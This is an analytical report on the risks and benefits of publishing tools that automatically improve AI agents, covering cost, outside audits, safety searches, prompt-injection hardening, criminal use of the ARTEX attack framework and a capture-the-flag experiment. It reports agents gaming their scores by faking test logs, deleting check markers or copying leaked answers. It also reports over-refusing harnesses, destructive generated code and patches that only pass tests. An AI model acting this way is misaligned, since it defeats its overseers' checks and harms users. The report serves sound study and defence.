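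Running the evaluator also costs money. Victor Dibia of Microsoft Research, who has worked on a commercial optimiser for agents, will speak about this in mid-December 2026. *Agents That Improve Over Time* (QCon AI, 2026), the published abstract for his talk, attributes most of the cost of a run to evaluation rather than the optimiser. According to the abstract, adoption depends on how easily teams can create evaluations and how long they have to wait for results, not on how sophisticated the search is. The abstract gives no figures, but its conclusion fits the shop's problem, because a free loop saves the shop only the smaller part of the expense.

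People who already have a good evaluator are therefore the first to gain. In March 2026, Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, adapted Karpathy's autoresearch to speed up Liquid, the company's open-source software for turning templates into web pages. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a coding agent ran about 120 experiments within two days. This led to 93 code changes that made parsing and rendering 53% faster and cut memory allocations by 61%, even though hundreds of contributors had worked on Liquid over 20 years. Lütke was improving ordinary software, not an agent, so the result is weak evidence of how well such loops improve agents. It does show how useful an existing evaluator can be. Liquid came with 974 unit tests, small programs that check whether each part still works, and Willison thinks the effort would have been impossible without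 them.

Another of Willison's examples concerns access to models. The developer Dan Woods used a variant of autoresearch to run Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model of 209 gigabytes, on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. After 90 experiments, the model produced more than 5.5 tokens (pieces of words) a second. Willison found the checks on its answer quality limited, and Woods later discovered that heavy compression had broken the model's ability to call tools, which agents need. A less compressed version fixed this and ran at 4.36 tokens a second.

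This model is one of those that could drive the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent in Roesner and Kohno's tests, so a public method now lets someone with a good laptop run a model that can drive a self-improvement loop. It is still very slow. At 4.36 tokens a second, a million tokens take more than two and a half days, and one evaluation of a harness can generate several times that many.

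The main objection to the argument from cost and access is that people can often get the same savings without a public release. Microsoft already offers an optimiser in a hosted service, which a company that only wants a cheaper help desk could use. Published code also lets users choose any model, change the loop and avoid depending on one provider, and it spreads some of this ability beyond the large laboratories.

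It can also let a company keep its customers' data on its own machines, but only if the proposer runs there too. In Yang and colleagues' set-up, the records of failed attempts went to a commercial model, and a cheaper proposer produced worse harnesses. So cost savings alone are a fairly weak reason to publish a tool's full code when a hosted version exists. They are a stronger reason when there is no hosted version or a user can't accept its terms.

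### Outside scrutiny

Outsiders need to run a tool to check its developer's claims, and they often need to change it to find out why it fails. Roesner and Kohno chose the three tools for their study of rigged benchmarks because the designs differed and the code was public. They tried different models and repeated the experiments with harmless benchmarks for comparison. The original Darwin Gödel Machine resisted their attack, so they rewrote one of its internal prompts to learn why. A customer of a hosted service could have done little of this. Roesner and Kohno also reported a fault in how Hyperagents hid test answers from the agent, and its developers confirmed the fault and the proposed repair.

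Such checks matter because improvement loops can produce misleading scores. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites recent studies in which apparent gains often came from overfitting or quirks of the evaluation rather than from better agents. A buyer who sees only the developer's score can't tell whether the agent improved. Another team that has the code can test the final agent on new tasks.

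However, publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Roesner and Kohno found the same fault in a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine dated August 2025, about a year before their study appeared. Fixing the official repository also doesn't fix copies that people downloaded earlier and never update.

A developer could also give the code privately to selected researchers. Roesner and Kohno needed the full code for their experiments, but they didn't need it to be public. However, the developer then has to decide in advance who is likely to find something, and may be reluctant to choose the harshest critics. If the code is public, a team the developer has never heard of can start work without asking. The need for scrutiny is therefore a strong reason to give some outsiders working code, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone.

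### Safety research

An improvement loop can raise a safety score in the same way as any other score. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) describes a tool that searches for harnesses in which several copies of a model work together, for example by debating an answer. The tool started from seven hand-designed harnesses from earlier published work. Over 20 generations, the proposer altered or combined the best ones, and the loop scored each new version on ordinary questions and on its responses to requests for harmful content.

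They ran this search three times, each time with a different test of ability, and report an average relative safety gain of 79.4%. The safest starting harness gave safe answers to 40.8% of the held-out requests. The harnesses chosen at the end of the three runs reached 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, increases of roughly 111%, 107% and 21%.

Rosser and Foerster also write that ability stayed the same or improved, which is true of the runs on general knowledge and graduate-level science. In the run on reading comprehension, however, the chosen harness scored 62.0, compared with 78.0 for the best starting harness, so some of the safety came with a loss of ability.

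The search also led to metric gaming. One harness gave safe answers 95.2% of the time, partly by apologising and refusing to help with anything outside its subject. A refusal counts as safe even when the question is harmless. Rosser and Foerster caught this by also testing helpfulness, and they excluded such cases when choosing the best results. The harness scored 49.6% on helpfulness, while most of the starting harnesses scored above 85%. A user who measured only safety would have kept it. When the aim was reversed, the same search produced agents that were less safe than the ones it started from but about as capable.

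More recent work applies such loops to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. For the shop, this could be a complaint containing text that tells the agent to send refunds to another account. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep the model fixed and search for a harness that resists these instructions. One model reads the records and diagnoses what went wrong, and another writes a new version of the harness. A version that completes too few ordinary tasks can't be used as the basis for later ones, which stops the search from favouring a harness that refuses everything. A second search then generates new attacks against the best harnesses, and the first search uses the attacks that succeed to improve the harnesses further.

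Attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 282 of 560 trials with the original harness and in 17 (3.0%) with the optimised one. With the optimised harness, the agent also completed slightly more of its users' tasks while under attack, 219 instead of 202. Several hand-designed defences stopped more attacks but left the agent nearly useless. One of them, CaMeL, blocked every attack in this comparison, but the agent completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks.

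Wang and colleagues then used the same harness with a different model, Qwen3.5-35B, without further search. Attack success fell from 32.1% to 0.9%. The benchmark was the same, so this shows the defence works with another model, but not that it works on new kinds of tasks. On a second benchmark, which covers a wider range of unsafe behaviour, the rate of unsafe results fell only from 82.6% to 62.0%, and helpfulness dropped by more than six points.

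Both studies draw on earlier publications. AgentBreeder took its starting harnesses from an earlier tool for designing agents, and Wang and colleagues describe their search as building on work that includes Meta-Harness and Self-Harness. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which scores security separately from function, borrows from the prompt optimiser GEPA the idea of keeping a frontier of good candidates. Publication has clearly helped safety researchers, although a detailed paper may sometimes have been enough.

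This benefit also depends on what users choose to measure. When Rosser and Foerster used AgentBreeder to improve ability alone, safety scores rose only modestly. A public tool will therefore produce much safer agents only if its users add a good safety test, and many will care mainly about cost or accuracy. A developer can make safety testing more likely by including such a test in the release. If the tool comes with only an accuracy score, the safety benefit will depend on a small number of researchers, who could perhaps have received the tool privately.

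### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The last argument is that defenders gain at least as much from a public tool as attackers do, because they can find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Security work suits improvement loops well because, as *CyberEvolver* (2026) points out, a program can often check whether an attack on a test system succeeded. The paper also calls self-improving tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses inherently dual-use, meaning they can serve attackers as well as defenders.

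Defenders have several advantages that attackers can't get by downloading a published tool. A bank may legally test its own systems as often as it likes, with access to private source code, internal records and staff who know the software. An attacker who probes the bank's live website thousands of times risks being noticed. Defenders may also have better models. In October 2026, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had merged its access programmes for security work into three tiers to bring its strongest bug-finding models to more defenders.

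These advantages don't always apply. Attackers can download open-source software and test it in private, just as its developers can. The better models favour defenders only because Anthropic limits who may use them, so that advantage doesn't support giving a tool to everyone.

The largest body of evidence on what defenders do when they can find security flaws faster comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 and in which it and its partners use its models to look for flaws in important software. Glasswing didn't involve a public agent-improvement tool, but it shows what happens when finding flaws becomes much easier, as it would if such a tool produced agents that were better at it. On one academic benchmark, models went from finding under 20% of known flaws at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding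 service for open-source software* (2026).

This can quickly help defenders that have their own staff. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser within two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe, almost a fifth as many such flaws as it fixed in all of 2025.

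Many open-source projects have only a few maintainers, often volunteers, to review changes and repair the code. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report to such projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger as of 2 November 2026, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Poireault (2026) cites these figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. VulnCheck also found that only 15 flaws had been marked as fixed since early September, while the number of candidate flaws had grown by nearly 12,000. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

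The ledger understates how many flaws have been repaired. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's own dashboard, which counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a repair (a patch), about 12% of those reported. The ledger lists only 217 of these as "fixed", about 4% of those reported. Neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products.

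The dashboard also allows a comparison over time. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted its figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

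The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled in these five months, from about 6% to 12%, so repair sped up. But Anthropic reported roughly 650 flaws a month while maintainers patched about 100, and the number still unpatched tripled. If maintainers are already working at their limit, a better tool for finding flaws lengthens their list and perhaps helps them decide what to repair first, but it leads to few extra repairs.

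Some reports in this backlog don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. According to Poireault, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, assessed 34 reports and concluded that 19 did not describe security flaws. Six more described real flaws of low severity. Many reports are also recent, and careful repairs take time.

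A false report still takes up hours of a maintainer's time, and a released patch protects only the people who install it. In a June 2026 article, Anthropic wrote that a large part of the real-world harm from security flaws comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices.

Human review is the slowest step. In November, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them. Anthropic now offers free scans and sends the results straight to the projects that ask for them. But according to its *OSS Scanner* page, the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This rule is sensible, but it makes the projects with the fewest people to fix flaws the least likely to benefit.

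Automatic repair might close the gap, but so far it has not been reliable enough. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs that left the rest of the program unchanged. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The study covers only six difficult cases, and newer models may do better. An improvement loop could raise the success rate, but it would favour these superficial repairs if its evaluator checked only whether the tests passed.

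An attacker may need only one working flaw, while a defender must confirm each flaw, repair it, release the patch and persuade people to install it. So far there is little sign that attackers have benefited from the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that anyone had exploited. Those figures don't cover flaws that attackers find themselves and keep secret.

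The ledger marks more than 1,600 entries as duplicates, and VulnCheck had predicted that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If other defenders can find the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too.

The claim that defenders gain at least as much as attackers is therefore most convincing when the defender controls the system and can change it quickly. If the shop used a loop like Wang and colleagues' to harden its help desk agent, it could install the new harness the same day without needing volunteers or customers to do anything. But the shop's website probably relies on dozens of open-source programs. If a public tool helps attackers find a flaw in one of them, the shop has to wait for a maintainer to fix it.

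## Misuse: running the loop on a harmful task

A criminal who downloads an agent-improvement tool has to supply the same things as the shop: a model, an evaluator and money for computing. The tool may still be of little use, because a loop needs a quick and reliable score, and some crimes don't provide one. Written out, the argument that publication helps wrongdoers runs as follows:

1. The improvement loop works on a harmful task as well as on a harmless one.
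2. Some harmful tasks have a success signal clear enough for automatic scoring.
3. Wrongdoers can get a model good enough to run the loop.
4. The resulting agent does noticeably more harm than the agents they could have used without the loop.
5. Publishing the tool therefore adds to the harm they do.

The first premise is well supported for the loop's code. Rosser and Foerster reversed the aim of their safety search, and the same program produced less safe agents. In March 2026, another group of researchers used Karpathy's autoresearch pattern to attack the safeguards of language models. If there is an obstacle, it is the model, since a commercial model may refuse to work on an agent for break-ins and its provider may close the account. The first premise is therefore useful to a criminal only to the extent that the third holds.

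### Which tasks suit a loop

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful account of the second premise, explaining why computer intrusion suits automatic improvement. Success is usually easy to verify, because an attacker either gains access to protected data or doesn't. Attackers also have money to pay for the computing. Ransomware alone, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is estimated to bring them more than a billion dollars a year.

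The third reason is that attackers can often repeat an attempt under the same conditions. Someone who studies a program on a private computer can restore it after every failure. But a live website may lock an account after a few wrong passwords or block the attacker's address, so each failure makes the next attempt harder. Wei and colleagues conclude that attackers of such systems must make their improvements in advance, on other material, and then try the real target only once.

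Because a search can take thousands of attempts, an attacker who uses the loop to improve an agent at intrusion has to run it on practice systems. The gains may not carry over to real systems, just as the shop's gains may not carry over to held-out tasks, and the attacker has fewer chances to check.

Fraud fits the conditions less well when the target is a person. Success means that the victim sends money, which may take weeks and depends on much besides the wording of a message. A gang can approach many people, but any of them may alert a bank or the police. The gang could get immediate scores by having a model rate the messages instead. However, the loop might then game the metric by finding messages that the model rates highly but that people don't fall for.

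Fraud against an automatic check is closer to intrusion, because the check accepts or rejects each attempt immediately. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon's security team observed a campaign that used deepfakes against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. The attackers used a ready-made agent platform. The campaign shows that criminals use agents for this kind of fraud, but not that they improve the agents with a loop.

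Harmful biological work fits the loop worst, because the real test of a biological procedure is a laboratory experiment, which takes materials, skill and time. If one experiment takes a week and a laboratory can run ten at once, the 2,500 attempts of a modest harness search would take 250 weeks, or almost five years. Laboratory automation could shorten this. A loop could score written answers about biology much faster, but a higher score would mean only that the agent answers questions better. The poor fit lowers the risk but does not rule it out, and average results are a misleading measure of that risk because a single success could do enormous damage.

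| Task | Is success easy to verify? | Can attempts be repeated? | Is there money in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, practised on a private copy | Yes, at once | Yes, as often as the budget allows | Yes, if the gain carries over to real systems |
| Intrusion into a live system | Yes | Only until the defences react | Yes |
| Fraud against an automatic check | Yes, at once | Until the operator notices | Yes |
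| Fraud against people | Yes, but late | With new victims, at some risk | Yes |
| Harmful biological work | Only by experiment | Slowly and at high cost | Rarely the motive |

### An experiment on hacking challenges

Wei and colleagues also measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget. They used capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent receives a description and usually some files, and a program checks the flag it submits. The main collection, InterCode CTF, has 100 challenges from a competition for high school students. Ten were unsolvable for technical reasons, such as servers that no longer ran. Wei and colleagues split the other 90 into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

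The agent consisted of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder and a harness that other researchers had built for such challenges. The imagined attacker had no stronger model to consult and no human hints, only the signal that an attempt had succeeded or failed. The budget was eight GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost less than $36. Within these limits, the attacker could change five things:

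- **The number of attempts.** The agent starts afresh after each failure.
- **The length of an attempt.** The agent may take more steps before it has to stop.
- **The task prompt.** After a failure, the model reads the record of what went wrong and adds advice for its next attempt at the same challenge.
- **The model.** The attacker trains it further on records of its own successes, 33 of them in this study.
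- **The harness.** A proposer rewrites the code that controls each step, using the scores of earlier versions on the development challenges.

The last of these is an improvement loop. Wei and colleagues took the method, including the instructions to the proposer, from ADAS, a tool for designing agents automatically that Hu, Lu and Clune had published in 2024. They had to describe the new environment and list common mistakes, but they didn't need a new search method. The same open-weight Qwen model served as both proposer and agent. This is direct evidence for the first premise, because a published method for improving agents also worked on hacking challenges.

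Before any changes, the agent solved 58% of the test challenges in a single attempt of up to 20 steps. The best of the five methods, rewriting the task prompt after each failure, raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 81%.

### More attempts or a better agent?

The two success rates don't measure the same thing. The 58% is the agent's success on one attempt. The higher figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. For plain repeats, Wei and colleagues calculate this chance with a standard formula:

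$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

Here n is the number of recorded attempts at a challenge, and c is the number that succeeded. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the record all failed, and 𝔼 denotes the average over all challenges. If an agent solved a challenge in 3 of 12 attempts, its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@2 is about 45%, so the same agent scores higher when k is larger.

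The appendix to the study makes it possible to separate the effect of extra attempts from that of a better agent. It gives the average number of test challenges, out of 36, that remained unsolved:

| Change | Unsolved before | Unsolved after | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plain attempts instead of one | 15.1 | 7.0 | More attempts |
| Ten attempts, with new advice after each failure | 16.2 | 6.7 | Mostly more attempts |
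| Up to 30 steps instead of 20 | 16.2 | 15.1 | A longer attempt |
| Further training of the model (five passes) | 16.2 | 16.8 | No gain in this count |
| Rewritten harness, one attempt | 16.2 | 13.2 | A better agent |

Most of the headline gain came from repeated attempts. Ten attempts without advice raised the success rate from 58% to about 81%, a relative increase of 39%, with no improvement to the agent. With advice after each failure, 0.3 fewer challenges remained unsolved at the end, although that series started from a slightly worse result. The advice applied to one challenge at a time, so it didn't make the agent better at new targets.

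With the rewritten harness, the agent solved about 63% of the challenges in one attempt, up from 55%. Simply giving the original agent a second attempt gained slightly more (3.6 extra challenges, compared with 3.0 from the new harness) and was much cheaper. At the study's prices, another attempt at all the test challenges cost about $1, while each round of the harness search cost about $9. However, an attacker pays for the search only once and can use the new harness on every later target, while extra attempts cost money each time and are impossible against a system that allows only one.

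The gain from the harness is also somewhat uncertain. The table's starting figures differ by about one challenge for the same agent, so a difference of three is not very large. Seven more rounds of search brought no further improvement, with 13.4 challenges unsolved after the ninth round. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the weak signal, because the proposer saw only an overall success rate for each version. Lee and colleagues later found that proposers do much better when they can read full records of failures, so a newer loop might find further improvements.

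The loop mainly stopped the agent from making clumsy mistakes, and there is little sign that it taught the agent new ways to solve the challenges. The original agent failed 2.9 challenges on average because its output was in the wrong format, and the new harness eliminated these failures. It also reduced repeated commands and wrong flags. But more attempts ran out of steps, 9.4 instead of 7.3.

The result for further training is less clear than the table suggests. The study's success curves show the model doing better on the test challenges after five passes through the training data, but the failure counts show it doing slightly worse. Any effect on a single attempt was probably small.

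The eight-point gain is a poor guide to what a loop would add to an attack agent in late 2026, because all of these measurements are from May 2025 and used a model from 2024. The model was weak even then. On harder collections, a single attempt by the unmodified agent solved only about 6.5 of 200 challenges from New York University's competition and 2.6 of 40 from Cybench. Models have become much better since, as Anthropic's figures for finding known security flaws show. A current model makes fewer formatting mistakes for a harness to correct, which would reduce the gain, but it is also better at proposing changes, which would increase it.

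Wei and colleagues' wider point, which has held up better, is that a safety test that gives an agent one attempt in a fixed harness underestimates what an attacker could do for a few dollars. They recommend that testers increase the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving.

### Criminal use of public agent software

ARTEX is the clearest case of criminals using published agent software. It is an open-source platform for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A user describes a goal in words, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX works with almost any language model. Accounts differ on whether it appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in July or August 2026. In an alert of 13 November, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), the FBI said malicious use of ARTEX had begun by August.

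According to that alert, some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign, attackers took about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions. Another campaign compromised customers of a cloud backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 connected organisations. Greig writes that Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, so ARTEX's users were not only ordinary criminals.

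The European Commission was among the victims. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports the Commission's confirmation that attackers used a publicly available AI tool against it in October. The news site Politico identified the tool as ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days. The Commission said it had found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data.

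The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and removed the code from GitHub in October. By then, other people had copied, adapted and archived it, and a commercial edition was also available. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and security testers, so the count doesn't measure criminal use. Attackers have used one offshoot, AntiFox, to steal credentials for Amazon's cloud service, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft of AWS credentials*.

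Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* documents an intrusion that used CyberStrikeAI, another framework like ARTEX, and affected four Amazon cloud accounts over 16 days. Google's threat researchers described a criminal group whose team of agents collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). It is unclear whether that group used public software, so its success can't be attributed to publication.

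In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reports more AI-assisted attacks since September, names ARTEX as the main framework and lists five others. It says attacks cost less largely because frameworks are widely available, along with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called ARTEX one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the US government's prescribed term for AI, so the FBI's title doesn't mean that the attackers have unusually powerful models. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" attacks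 with automated AI tools, but neither agency has published a number.

The FBI and the NCSC agree that these frameworks make attacks faster and cheaper. The FBI adds that they let people with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. This resembles the invented case in which an easy tool attracts hundreds of fraud groups, and the number of new users causes most of the harm. The NCSC puts more emphasis on the limits of these attacks. It says the attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, their agents generate a lot of activity that defenders can detect, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen.

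Earlier in November, British officials had also said that exploitation of security flaws was not yet rising as fast as the number of flaws being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). This is compatible with the later warning, because attackers can use agents to try old weaknesses on more systems without exploiting many of the newly discovered ones.

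### Where attackers get their models

These cases largely confirm the third premise for attackers who only want to run an agent. In the ARTEX installations that the FBI analysed, DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common choice because they were capable and cheap and showed few safeguards. The Hacker News also reports that Google suspects a group linked to China of running an open-weight model inside hacked cloud accounts, where no model provider could monitor it.

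Other attackers steal access to AI models. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to collect the keys that customers use to pay for these models. The groups then used the stolen keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys. The cost of computing therefore hardly limits how many attempts these groups can make, and the provider sees their activity under an honest customer's name.

A model that can run an attack agent may not be able to improve one. None of the three open-weight models that Roesner and Kohno tested could run Hyperagents, although two could run simpler tools. But Wei and colleagues got a modest gain from a much older open-weight model acting as its own proposer. So a shortage of suitable models may limit which loops criminals can run and how well those loops work, but it no longer prevents them from running one.

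### No reported improvement loop

None of these accounts describes an attacker running an improvement loop. They all concern ready-made agents, some of which people had adapted.

The NCSC and the FBI describe agents that read an error and try something else during an attack. They do not describe a search for a better version of the agent, although some of their wording could suggest one. The NCSC credits the frameworks with "instantly learning from their failures", and the FBI lists the rapid modification of failed requests as a sign of an AI agent at work. People also still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup.

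The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that no attacker has done this. A group would run the loop on its own machines before the attack, so the victim's records would show an effective agent but not how it became effective. To detect the loop, investigators would need to see the attackers' computers or logs. They have examined some ARTEX installations closely enough to identify the models in use, and might have found a loop there. But a careful group would probably keep its development work elsewhere.

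ARTEX is therefore good evidence about publishing attack agents, but only indirect evidence about publishing tools that improve agents. It shows that criminals find and use public agent software within weeks, and that removing the original doesn't stop them. But ARTEX was built for breaking into systems and worked as soon as it was installed. A general agent-improvement tool comes with no attack agent and no evaluator for hacking, and most people who download it probably don't want either.

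### What a loop would add to a ready-made attack agent

The fourth premise is the least certain. Criminals can already download agents that break into computer systems, and such agents have compromised banks and government bodies. The marginal uplift of an agent-improvement tool is whatever it adds to what those agents can already do.

Running the loop may add little against poorly defended targets. An attacker whose agent fails at one company can try the next, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that another cheap attempt helps about as much as a better harness. According to the NCSC, current frameworks already succeed through speed and persistence against organisations that neglect basic security. An attacker could break into more of these organisations with a somewhat better agent, but could also do so by running the existing agent for longer.

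A loop is more useful against a well-defended target that allows only one or two attempts. The attacker can't make up for a lack of skill by trying many times, and so has a reason to spend money on preparation. Few criminals choose such targets when easier ones are available, but states do, and some of them could build their own loop. A public tool saves those states some work and perhaps a few weeks.

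A loop could also let attackers use smaller models, as Yang and colleagues' searches did for routine office work. Attackers already prefer cheap models, and providers can't monitor a model that runs on an attacker's own machines. If a loop did the same for intrusion work, it would weaken providers' control as well as cut attackers' costs. That is far from certain, because the office gains were greatest on repetitive tasks. A loop may therefore help more with searching many systems for the same weakness than with moving through an unfamiliar network, which is less repetitive.

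Attackers could also use a loop to make their agents harder to detect, by counting detection as a failure. The NCSC warns that the noise that now reveals these frameworks may disappear if later ones are designed for stealth. But attackers would need a realistic copy of the defences to test against, and the improvements might not work against a company with different defences.

Fewer people could do any of this than could install ARTEX, because they would have to set up practice systems, write the scoring code and recognise false gains. People with "minimal technical expertise", in the FBI's words, are unlikely to manage it. A highly skilled group could, but it could also write a basic loop in an afternoon, as Churchill's 110-line version suggests. The published tool most helps groups between these two levels of skill, which can build an evaluator but would not have built a good loop.

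Such a group can also share its optimised agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that five groups run a loop and each steals an extra $4,000 a month with the resulting agent, for a total of $20,000 a month in added harm. If one group then publishes its agent, and 1,000 less skilled criminals each steal an extra $500 a month with it without ever using the improvement tool, the added harm rises by $500,000 a month. The spread of ARTEX copies after October suggests that a published agent could reach such criminals quickly, and that the developer of the original tool could do nothing about it.

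## Harm to people who run the tool in good faith

A shop that only wants a better help desk can still end up with an agent that deletes orders, cheats on its tests or helps a thief. Four hazards can cause this, and each enters the loop at a different point:

| Hazard | How it arises in the loop | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive generated code | The tool runs code that a model has just written and nobody has read | A new version deletes customer records during a test |
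| Metric gaming | The tool keeps the version with the best score, however it got that score | The winning version has disabled part of the scoring |
| Lost safe behaviour | The score stays the same when a good habit that nobody measures disappears | The new agent gives out addresses that the old one kept private |
| Tampered inputs | An outsider wrote the tasks, the scoring code or a program that the agent uses | The agent acquires a flaw that the outsider can exploit |

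A sandbox limits the damage that generated code can do during the search, but it doesn't help once the shop deploys a bad agent outside it.

### Code that nobody has read

In a test environment, the clean-up prompt made the Meta-Harness agent delete things it still needed, but this lowered the score by only a few points. If the agent had had access to the shop's live order system, the same prompt could have destroyed real orders before the loop computed a score.

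Generated code can also cause harm later, when an agent reuses a tool it wrote for an easier job. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* with 25 pairs of tasks and eight models. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive and could save the program it used as a tool. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a file path designed to reach protected parts of the computer.

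On average, a judging model rated the agent's work on the second task unsafe in 65.5% of cases. In about half of these, the saved tool was insecure. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a necessary check. These results show that a tool can work correctly on the task it was written for and be dangerous on the next one. The 65.5% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary work would go wrong, because each pair of tasks targeted a known type of weakness.

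### Scores that rise without better work

The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine documented a clear case of metric gaming in their tool. The model inside their agent sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running the command. In one example from *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the tool, the agent wrote a fake log of passing tests. It later mistook the log for a real record of its work and concluded that its changes had passed.

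Zhang and colleagues then used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix the problem. The program added special markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating a tool call. The loop scored each agent on three programming tasks. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding invented results, or up to two if it also used tools in every call to the model.

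Over 150 rounds, the loop found two promising agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67 and had made real progress. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, because it had stopped writing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and the check had nothing to detect. Comments in its code described the edit as a move to a "structured format", which sounds like routine tidying.

A user who sorted the agents by score would have picked number 114. According to Sakana AI, the developers caught the problem because the tool keeps a traceable record of every change. They had already hidden the scoring functions from the agent, and they found that it gamed the score more often when it could see them. Hiding the functions did not fully prevent gaming because the score depended on a log that the agent's own code produced.

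An evaluator can also leak the answers. In the released code of Hyperagents, each programming task came in a folder managed by Git, a program that stores earlier and later versions of files. The tool reset the folder to a version without the hidden tests and the reference solution, but both remained in the stored history. In preliminary runs, Roesner and Kohno saw Sonnet 4.5 look through the history and copy the answers. They fixed this leak in Hyperagents, and the same leak in the released code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, by deleting the history.

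The published Hyperagents scores may be unaffected, because the older models in that study may never have found the fault in the evaluator. Someone who downloaded the code and switched to a newer model could have mistaken copied answers for progress. The same code may therefore do no harm until a more capable model finds the fault.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* looked for such problems in the published records of five systems. It defines tampering as any edit that, for whatever reason, makes results invalid, incomplete or wrongly recorded, or exceeds the agent's permissions. The auditing model, GPT 5.6 Luna, reported at least one case in 84.6% of rounds for ADAS, 73.6% for Hyperagents and 63.1% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but only 18.3% for AFlow, which rearranges the steps of an agent's work.

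These figures probably overstate the problem. In a test with planted edits, the same auditor wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if each round contained ten edits, it would raise a false alarm in almost half of the rounds with only harmless edits. It also missed about a quarter of the planted faults. The audit is good evidence that tampering occurs in several tools, but weak evidence of how often it occurs.

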